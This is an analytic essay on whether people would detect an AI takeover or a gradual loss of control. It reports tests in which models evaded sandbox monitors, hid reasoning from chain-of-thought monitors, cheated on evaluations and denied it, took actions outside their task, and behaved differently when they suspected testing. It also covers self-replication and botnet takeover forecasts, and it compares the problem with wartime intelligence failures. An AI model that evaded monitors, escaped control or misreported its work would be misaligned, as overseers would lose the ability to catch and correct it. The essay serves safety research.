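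One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

Planning a takeover is much harder than any problem a student can solve in 40 minutes, so a model would probably still have to write out a great deal of reasoning. Recent models struggle to keep something out of their written reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words, so a takeover plan would be hard to hide there today. Hiding one would get easier with each generation that can reason more without writing it down.

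The trend will be difficult to reverse. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues looked for its causes. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models become more intelligent. Companies want most of these changes for other reasons, so they are unlikely to give them up.

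Monitors can also watch what a model does. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, sealed-off test environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. This is more reassuring than the 45% figure, because a takeover would need many complicated steps.

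The evidence above concerns what models can hide, and the evidence on whether their intentions show in practice is mixed. In July, AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and that, when asked, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, but a monitor that relied on their reasoning would still have missed many of these cases.

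In other AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra often wrote that an action was outside its task and then took it anyway, so a monitor reading that text would have had a written admission.

Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, or it may be harder to monitor, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. The result is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's story of engineers who learn that smarter AI is safer.

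Anthropic and AISI have a similar dispute about models newer than Claude Mythos 5, which used malicious code and invented identities in AISI's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that the newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized that they were being tested.

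Models often suspect that they are being tested. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI searched six models' written reasoning for this suspicion. Depending on the model, it appeared in 57 to 84% of attempts at one test, but also in 5 to 24% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. A hostile AI this suspicious would behave well in most tests. It would also have trouble telling a real opportunity from a trap, which could keep it from acting as long as developers kept making their tests more realistic.

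### Amodei's forecast

In a September 12, 2026 essay that Franzen quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would be much more conspicuous than a treacherous turn. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* gives more of his reasoning, which starts from the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage.

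Many security experts disagreed. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News, in *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. John Thickstun of Cornell said the agents would need enormous computing power, which requires scarce chips and human help to get them. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, contrasted such agents with ordinary botnets, which cost little to run. Lee said the agents are constrained because companies can monitor and cut off those that use commercial models, and whoever runs open models has to pay for computing.

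Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he suggests that an AI might get itself running on an outside company's hardware, either by paying or without the paying customers knowing it was there. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, who saw the Hugging Face attack as an example of negligence, not of an extremely capable AI.

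Part of the disagreement is about the words "entire internet". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack needn't reach the whole internet to be a disaster. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The objections about computer diversity and computing power are much weaker against this smaller claim.

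In October, Anthropic tried to answer the objection that AI models are too large to spread and couldn't find enough computing power. *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (Global News, 2026) reports that Anthropic found medium-sized models could already do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves from machine to machine. They did this across a simplified test network but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration".

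Stronger evidence about hacking ability came in December, from tests on a simulated company network that AISI had built with serious defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, failed in every attempt to take it over. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network in real time, and the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. So the ability to break in has grown about as fast as Amodei feared, but there is much less evidence that a swarm could survive people's efforts to remove it. His forecast period runs from March to September 2027.

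In Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano sees a high risk of a full AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. He says the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, says current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report calls the risk "unusually ambiguous".

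An internet-wide botnet would be a poor way to take power secretly. Millions of hijacked machines would attract attention quickly, so D might be only hours or days. The botnet would also depend on electricity and hardware that people control. A hostile AI might still make this premature move if it expected its developer to replace it soon. R would be the hard part. Anthropic warns that such a botnet would have no central point to shut off, so removing it could mean disconnecting huge numbers of machines still in use.

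## Would people notice a gradual loss of control?

A gradual loss of control would not require a botnet or a secret plan. People would see most of the individual changes, but they would find it hard to agree on the combined effect in time to reverse it.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People can put pressure on institutions, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. This need gives even a bad government a reason to keep its people alive and able to work.

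AI could weaken that need. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on AI companies. A general strike could cost it most of its income, so it would have to negotiate. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it at most 20% of its revenue, and AI could do many of the strikers' jobs. The strikers would have much less power, even though their legal rights were the same.

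*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that even an AI limited to conversation gains power over events as its user stops checking its answers. The harm an answer can do depends on how readily people follow it, and that changes as they use the system. So if a developer checks before release that no single answer could do much harm, that finding may not hold later.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar slide in administration. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People get out of practice and eventually can't challenge the decisions.

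Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't necessarily notice a gradual loss of control and coordinate to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, and each success makes them richer. A state that depends on AI profits for revenue also has less reason to listen to voters, and AI gives it better tools for influencing them.

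This is a better explanation of why people might fail to coordinate than of why they might fail to notice. Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), comes closer to explaining the failure to notice. People who hear that workers may lose their economic power often reply that the state will redistribute income. If Kulveit says the state may stop needing its citizens, they reply that democratic values will restrain it. If he says AI may come to dominate culture, they appeal to the economy or the state again. Each reply is reasonable, but all three systems would be losing their need for people at the same time.

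So experts on each system could see the problem in their own field and expect another field to solve it. But Kulveit presents this as a personal observation, and some of those experts may have considered the argument and found it weak.

### When every measure improves

Christiano described a related failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well, so it will get very good at anything people can measure quickly. What people want is often harder to measure. It is easier to train AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to train it to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources.

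Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 60% of them. The police tell an AI system to reduce the 6,000 reported burglaries. The system lowers the count by lengthening the reporting form, which discourages victims from reporting. Burglaries rise by a fifth to 12,000, but victims now report only 40% of them, so the police record 4,800, a fifth fewer than before.

Somebody would probably catch this today. Christiano expects people to keep catching such problems and improving the measures for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, they become too hard for people to correct directly, so people give that job to AI too, with another measurable target. By then even experts disagree about whether things are going well, because people really are getting richer. He thinks there may never be a distinct point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

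Leaders could keep their titles while losing control. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order that is ignored. They panic and respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions and may fail too. Christiano also worries that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, which could have served as a warning shot by revealing the danger before it became irreversible.

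Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI do what people intend. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if AI did what its developers wanted, because those developers would mostly be companies and governments with their own interests.

### Small steps, automated instruments and willing users

People could miss a gradual loss of control because no single step looks decisive. Suppose an agency rejects any proposal that would reduce people's influence over its decisions by more than 10%. Over several years, it approves 20 proposals that each remove 5% of people's remaining influence. People are left with about 36% of their original influence (0.95²⁰), though the agency never broke its rule. Comparing each proposal with the original arrangement, rather than the one it would replace, would have revealed the cumulative loss.

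No real agency can measure influence that neatly. Sienicki and Sienicki note that any such assessment involves value judgments about which forms of influence matter. They also describe how delegations that are each reasonable can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could cede human authority through small decreases before anyone detected them.

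The tools people would use to notice a loss of control could also fail because AI runs them. In the burglary example, a survey of households would reveal the true trend, but if AI designs and conducts the survey and summarizes the results, the survey may fail in the same way as the police figures. Christiano compares safeguards to an immune system and says they work only while they can outthink what they guard against. To keep up, people would have to automate the safeguards, which could then go wrong too.

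This can happen without the AI plotting anything. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the idea, Tom Davidson (2025) imagines companies that stop offering truthful AI on certain topics because it makes them look bad. Eventually, even their own staff may have no truthful AI to ask about those topics.

People could keep taking some measurements themselves, but it would cost money. In the burglary example, about 5% of households were burgled before the change and 6% after it. Telling those rates apart reliably would take about 8,000 interviews each year. A city might well stop paying human interviewers if AI could do the same survey for almost nothing.

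Or people might notice the change and like it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to believe false things, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. Even the most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these problems more highly than average. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

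Such conversations seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but that may only reflect a change in who sends feedback. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. The ratings matter more here because they suggest people can prefer the conversations that weaken their own judgment.

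### Is acceptance a failure to recognize?

Handing a task to a machine isn't necessarily a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which a machine can help with. Davidson goes further and says refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

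People can accept a loss of control without recognizing it, depending on what they think they are accepting. Suppose 70% of voters support letting AI decide court cases, but only 30% would support it if they knew that nobody could ever reverse it. The 40% who would change their minds know that they are handing over the decisions, but not that the change is permanent. This mistake matters most here because they think they can still take control back.

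The 30% recognize that people are losing control of the courts and think the result is worth it. For them, the recognition delay A is over, but they never begin a response because they don't want one. This isn't a failure of recognition just because others would choose differently.

But their approval is weaker evidence if AI helped produce it. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit points out that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape their preferences. People born later wouldn't have made the choice themselves.

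People may also lose the ability to reverse a choice while most of them still support it. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that after enough delegation, people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes. He said that by then almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing them, and that most of those actors would be AIs.

### A power grid with nobody to run it

A hypothetical company runs a national power grid. Its operators handle dispatch, deciding minute by minute which power stations should run and how hard, so that supply matches demand.

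| Year | Who runs the grid | What happens if the company switches the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operators, with advice from AI | Operators carry on at slightly higher cost |
| 4 | Operators, who accept nearly all of the advice | Operators carry on but make more mistakes |
| 6 | AI, with 60 trained operators on standby | Operators take over within hours |
| 10 | AI, with 39 trained operators left | There are too few for a full crew, and some regions lose power |
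| 20 | AI, on a grid rebuilt to need its speed | No human crew could keep the power on |

By year 4, the operators accept 99% of the AI's advice. That alone doesn't show whether they are still thinking, because if the advice is right 99% of the time, careful and careless operators will accept about the same amount. The company could find out by putting 50 bad recommendations into a training exercise and counting how many the operators catch. If they catch five rather than 45, they are no longer making decisions.

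The company keeps its leverage in Year 6 because the standby crew can take over within hours, even though this looks like the decisive step and would be the one in the news. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. Here, the company no longer controls individual power stations, but it still decides how much to spend and how reliable the supply should be.

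In year 10, the company loses the leverage it would have in an emergency. Running the grid by hand takes 40 people. Each year 10% of the trained operators leave and the company doesn't replace them, so after four years only 39 remain. The number falls below 40 when an engineer retires, without anyone making a decision that day. At the same rate, the company could keep saying for more than 30 years that it employs people who know how to run the grid.

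The company could still recover in year 10 by training new operators for perhaps two years while the AI kept the power on. That would work if the company had merely become dependent on the AI, but probably not if the AI were hostile and could see the training program. By year 20, even a cooperative AI couldn't hand the grid back without years of rebuilding.

So when the company loses its leverage depends on why it wants to take back control. If it has slowly become uneasy about its dependence, it has until about year 20, minus the time needed for training. If it discovers an attempted takeover, it had to have acted before year 10. Gradual dependence therefore shortens the time available to stop a sudden takeover. Kulveit similarly notes that gradual disempowerment makes coups by people more likely.

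### What late-2026 figures can measure

Labor's share of income is an obvious measure to track because Kulveit and colleagues' argument begins with the economy needing workers. US pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The share was about 58% in 1970, and its decline since then has many causes besides AI, including weaker unions and globalization.

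Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that labor's share recently fell from 53.7% to 52.9% in a single quarter in a separate government series covering businesses outside farming. But the AI boom can lower labor's share before AI replaces anyone. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), the economist Ray Perryman explains that about 17 cents of every dollar of gross income covers worn-out equipment. Computers wear out quickly, so heavy investment in them raises that amount and leaves a smaller share for wages.

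Even a better figure for labor's share of income would measure only what companies pay people, not who makes the decisions. If a bank kept all its loan officers and had them approve whatever its AI recommended, labor's share wouldn't change. A falling share could also mean that power is moving to a few wealthy owners rather than to AI.

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were also adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people still wrote nearly a fifth of it, each engineer could have been writing up to 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. AI's share can therefore rise sharply without people writing less code, though each engineer has far more code to check.

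The share of code changes that need human help would be more informative, because it would measure how much of the work would stop without people. A fall from 90% to 10% at a leading AI company would be strong evidence that the company was ceasing to need its engineers' judgment. But the figure could stay high even if engineers approved every change without reading it, because their approval may count as human help. The company would therefore also have to record how often engineers found a mistake or changed the plan.

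*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google intends to keep human oversight of AI's role in building AI because of concerns about losing control. Figures on this work would help outsiders judge whether the oversight was real.

Of the three, the ability to operate manually is the closest to leverage itself. The grid company could measure it by having its standby crew run the grid for a day. In year 10, this exercise would have revealed the missing operator, even though the AI's share of dispatch decisions hadn't changed since year 6.

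A successful exercise on a mild spring day wouldn't show that the crew could cope in a winter storm. It also wouldn't show whether hospitals, banks and ports could all go back to manual work in the same week, or whether the country's leaders would order it. Exercises cost money and risk blackouts, so a company that had gone ten years without needing its standby crew would be tempted to cancel them.

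### Would slow change leave time to correct it?

Davidson thinks people would notice a gradual loss of control. They could study it as it happened and use AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden takeover might be unstoppable by the time it became apparent. Davidson therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until later.

People have corrected slow harms before. In 1974 chemists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. But a gradual loss of control could weaken the abilities people would need to correct it, whereas the chemicals did not weaken governments' ability to measure ozone or pass laws. The 13 years between the warning and the agreement may also be too long. If the grid company took that long to respond to the change in year 6, and then trained operators for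 two years, the operators would be ready in year 21, one year too late.

Davidson also doubts that everyone could lose power if AI were well aligned, because people would own the AI systems and live on the profits, or governments would tax those profits and share them out. One of the paper's authors replied that living this way makes people much more dependent on the state. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on investments or a pension may starve if somebody takes that income away.

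Davidson adds that a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them in time to coordinate. Kulveit answers that leaders can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. The monarch once set the duties and spent the money, but now has almost no say in either. Future leaders could similarly end up signing whatever their governments' AI systems had drafted.

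A reader objected that English kings lost their power in obvious ways, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, because those kings knew they were losing. But knowing this didn't save them, and according to the same reader, later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully when Parliament asked.

Another of the paper's authors suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then takes over. Each leader who took the deal would pressure rivals to do the same. Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, anyone who wants to can see what is happening, while others deny it or deny that it is bad. Davidson still guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone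 is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' describe changes that reinforce each other but mostly leave out the people who would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for protection against AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

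This history makes it hard to believe that nobody would notice. It gives less reason to think people could stop the change, since Jedlička accepts that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work best when employers need the strikers, so workers would have to strike before employers could replace them with AI. Protests may not persuade the people in charge that they are losing control, because a fight over jobs looks like an ordinary labor dispute. Jedlička also expects many people who depend on the AI industry for their living to take its side.

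Comparing countries might also help people notice a loss of control. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so people in a fast-moving country could compare their lives with those in a slower one. But Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. If two equal economies grew at 6% and 3% a year, the faster one would be about 40% larger after 12 years. Most people in the slower country would then see a richer neighbor that had handed more to AI, and might reasonably want to copy it. They would be less likely to see that the neighbor could no longer run its power grid without AI, unless it had tried and failed.

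## Why have governments been surprised despite warnings?

An army on the border is much easier to see than a slow loss of influence, and governments pay large staffs to watch for hostile armies. Big attacks have surprised them anyway, often after months of warnings. Sometimes nobody had collected the crucial evidence. In other cases people misread the evidence, or read it correctly and failed to act.

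A government lengthens the detection delay, D, when it overlooks evidence, and the recognition delay, A, when it misreads evidence. A leader who hears a correct warning and dismisses it also lengthens A, and some of the worst surprises happened this way.

### Six signs before Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,400 people. The table lists six signs that preceded the attack. Most appear in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the National Park Service's *Remembering Pearl Harbor* and the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*. Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote the last of these soon after the attack.

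| Date in 1941 | Sign | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | A Peruvian diplomat's report that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor | US ambassador in Tokyo, then the State Department | Nothing, having no good way to check it |
| Late November | Several Japanese carriers disappear | Naval intelligence in Hawaii | Told the fleet's commander |
| November 27 | A "war warning" from Washington | Army and navy commanders in Hawaii | Guarded against sabotage and submarines |
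| December 3 | News that Japanese diplomats are destroying their codes | The same commanders | Little, having heard similar reports before |
| December 7, 6:47 a.m. | A US destroyer sinks a submarine near the harbor entrance | An admiral on shore | Wondered if an attack was starting, then dismissed the idea |
| December 7, 7:02 a.m. | Radar shows a huge formation of planes 130 miles to the north | Two privates and a lieutenant | Assumed the planes were American |

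The attack began at about 7:55, 53 minutes after the radar sighting.

The worst gap in the evidence was the position of Japan's aircraft carriers. On December 2, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer whether they could be just off Honolulu without anyone knowing, and the officer said yes. *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941* (Cox, 2021), a history written for the US Navy, adds that the navy had lost track of the carriers several times in the previous year, for up to three weeks, so their disappearance proved little. Kimmel had 69 long-range patrol planes, far too few to search in every direction around the clock. Washington had also recommended photographing islands that Japan controlled, but nobody did it, according to a 1946 review of the congressional inquiry that is now on the CIA's website.

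Officials in Washington knew things that Kimmel didn't, because they could read Japan's main diplomatic code. They guarded this secret so closely that the few people with access each went through hundreds of raw messages, and nobody wrote an overall assessment. The head of the navy assumed that Kimmel was getting the messages. Cox thinks the messages contained plenty of indications that Pearl Harbor was a target. The historian David Kahn, whom Moretti cites in *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks*, found no evidence in them of the plan to attack. Both may be right, since a message could show interest in the harbor without mentioning an attack.

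Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the best-known explanation of why nobody connected the warnings. She called a clue to what an enemy will really do a "signal", and the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it "noise". In 1941, many clues pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The signals about Hawaii were scattered across several agencies, and secrecy and bureaucracy delayed them. In a later study, she added that people forget the noise first, so the signals look much clearer in hindsight.

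Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, wrote the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor (quoted at length in SKMurphy, 2018, a business blog). He blamed officials less for how they read the signals than for how they prepared. They expected a war, but they prepared for Japan's obvious moves and failed to hedge against the one it made. Schelling called this "a poverty of expectations". He argued that a danger people haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and don't plan for it.

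This is only partly fair to Kimmel. American carriers had surprised Pearl Harbor's defenders with mock attacks in at least four major exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, so he knew that it could happen. But he didn't know that in late October Japan had worked out how to drop torpedoes in water as shallow as the harbor's. American torpedoes couldn't do this, and American officers tended to assume that Japan's technology was worse than their own. Bombs alone would probably have done far less damage to battleships. So his estimate of the danger was reasonable until about six weeks before the attack, when it went out of date without his knowing.

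The commanders in Hawaii responded to the warning of November 27 by preparing for the wrong danger. General Walter Short, who commanded the army there, thought sabotage was most likely. He had his crews park their planes close together so that guards could watch them, which made the planes easier to bomb. Washington's orders also discouraged a stronger response. In one message, quoted by OLLI at George Mason University, Washington told the army not to alarm civilians and to tell as few officers as possible. Washington also canceled a mock air raid on the harbor, planned for November 29, to avoid provoking Japan. A few days later, the Japanese carriers launched their planes from the area where the American carrier in that exercise had been operating.

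The lieutenant who heard about the radar sighting was new to the job and untrained. According to the National Park Service, he took the planes for American bombers due from the mainland that morning, though Knox's report says he thought they came from an American carrier. Radar had also picked up two Japanese scout planes at about 6:45. The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* says two unidentified planes would have been extremely unlikely to cause a major alarm.

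Knox thought that proper use of the radar report would have prevented most of the damage. He may have been too optimistic about the ships. About a quarter of the fleet's machine guns had crews ready and began firing almost immediately, but Cox explains that the navy's antiaircraft weapons were poor. They brought down 29 of 350 planes. The warning would have made more difference at the airfields, where crews had locked away the fighters' ammunition.

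### Stalin and the eighty-seven warnings

Joseph Stalin had much better warnings than Kimmel. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, in Operation Barbarossa. Stalin had received 87 separate and credible warnings of the invasion, by one count given in *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of David Murphy's book of the same name. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of archive documents, includes a June 5 report to Stalin on German, Hungarian and Romanian troops near the border.

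On June 16, Soviet agents in Berlin reported that Hitler had made the final decision to attack on June 22. Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) quotes an intelligence official who said that the message went directly to the Soviet leadership and that Stalin called a meeting for the next day.

On the night of June 21, a German sergeant crossed the border and told Soviet interrogators that Germany would attack in the morning. According to Ziemke, a historian of the Red Army, two generals then brought Stalin a draft order to send frontline troops to their positions. Stalin said the Germans might have sent the sergeant to provoke such a move. He instead ordered commanders to watch for provocations, prepare for a possible surprise attack and do nothing else without special permission. Within days the Germans had surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops.

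The Soviet agents had collected the evidence, and the two generals had read it correctly. Stalin dismissed it because he was sure Hitler wouldn't attack before finishing the war with Britain. German deception supported this belief. In two letters that Murphy found in Russian sources, Hitler apparently told Stalin that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing, and gave his word of honor that Germany wouldn't attack. Some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine, but the explanation was convincing because it fitted what Stalin already thought.

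Michael Handel, who studied military deception, argued that deceiving an enemy takes little labor or money and helps a weaker side make up for its weakness. Cynthia Grabo, a Pentagon warning analyst for three decades, suggested in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that senior officials might be easier to deceive than their staff because they see less of the detailed evidence and so rely more on what they already believe.

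Stalin could also use his theory to explain away any new warning. He suspected a conspiracy to deceive him about Germany, so he expected to receive warnings like Churchill's. Suppose the 87 warnings were independent, and each was only 1.1 times as likely to arrive if Germany was about to invade as if it wasn't. Together they would have multiplied the odds of an invasion by 1.1⁸⁷, or about 4,000. But if Stalin thought that conspirators would send each warning whether or not Germany was about to invade, all 87 would have left his estimate of the odds unchanged.

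The real warnings weren't independent, and Steury thinks Murphy accepts some of them too readily. For example, German troop movements in July 1940 may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Even so, Steury agrees with Murphy that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible.

Stalin's officers also had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling him the truth and died by firing squad in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered after suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin.

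### Crying wolf

Three of the signs before the attack on Pearl Harbor alarmed no one, partly because no attack had followed similar signs in the past. The Japanese carriers had vanished before, earlier reports had described Japanese officials burning their codes, and ships had recently reported several submarines near the harbor. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people disbelieve a true one.

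A warning can also be correct when given and turn out false later. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly set dates for attacking Western Europe and then postponed the attack, often at the last minute. Grabo writes that some of the warnings came from the deputy head of German military intelligence, who was telling a Dutch officer what he knew. By the time Germany attacked on May 10, 1940, the French and the Dutch had heard so many warnings that they failed to alert their forces.

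A false alarm also damaged the credibility of Israel's military chief of staff, David Elazar, before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973, starting the Yom Kippur War. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) reports that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. When no attack came in May, Elazar lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had been challenging, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them. In October he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues.

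Someone who always denies that war is coming can have an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a retired researcher who had served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried people came to him predicting war, and he told them they were wrong. He was mistaken only twice, about the two world wars, which gave him a success rate of about 96%.

Acting on warnings makes their track record even harder to judge. Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, pointed out that an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may cancel the attack, which makes the analysts who predicted it look wrong. Suppose an intelligence service raises 20 alarms, and the enemy is planning to attack in ten of those cases. If the defenders mobilize each time and this persuades the enemy to call off eight attacks, their leaders will see 20 alarms and two attacks. They will conclude that the service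 was right 10% of the time, when it was right half the time.

The staff at OpenAI who received an alert about its agents on June 27, 2026, were in a similar position. If they had stopped the test, the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, but nobody would have known what the staff had prevented, and their colleagues might have complained about the lost work. Unlike Israel in May 1973, however, AI developers can often check afterwards whether the threat was real, because they can read what the agents wrote about their plans.

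### Are such failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, Betts argues that leaders are usually most at fault. They often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and reorganizing the analysts can't fix this. Each remedy also creates new problems. For example, if analysts always present the worst case, leaders soon stop listening.

The Yom Kippur War supports Betts's argument. After the war, proposed reforms in Israel included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence, a restructured military intelligence service and a central unit to evaluate evidence. Betts lists an American counterpart for each. The United States had already tried nearly all of these measures, but the war had surprised it too.

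Opposite habits can also lead to the same failure. Before the 1974 crisis in Cyprus, American leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to careful analysis. In 1973, analysts had concluded that war was unlikely, and people ignored raw reports to the contrary. A rule of trusting analysts would have helped in 1974 but hurt in 1973.

Grabo rejected the idea that failure is inevitable. She agreed that collecting more data rarely solves the problem, but noted that there had nearly always been significant signs, which somebody had misjudged or failed to present convincingly. She thought people could learn to do better. She also thought a warning could be useful without being certain. If American commanders had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10% in early December, they would probably have dispersed the fleet.

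Grabo and Betts disagree less than they seem to. Betts argues that no reform can eliminate surprise, while Grabo claims only that training can make it less common. Grabo's claim is more useful for AI, because avoiding even half of all dangerous surprises would leave people much better off. But a single failure could be permanent, which makes Betts's claim more worrying.

The Battle of Midway shows that the same organization can fail and then succeed. Before Pearl Harbor, Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii had told Kimmel that they didn't know where four of Japan's carriers were. Over the following months they learned to read part of Japan's main naval code and worked out that the next big attack would be on Midway. According to the National WWII Museum, this intelligence was instrumental in the American victory there in June 1942, when US planes sank four Japanese carriers.

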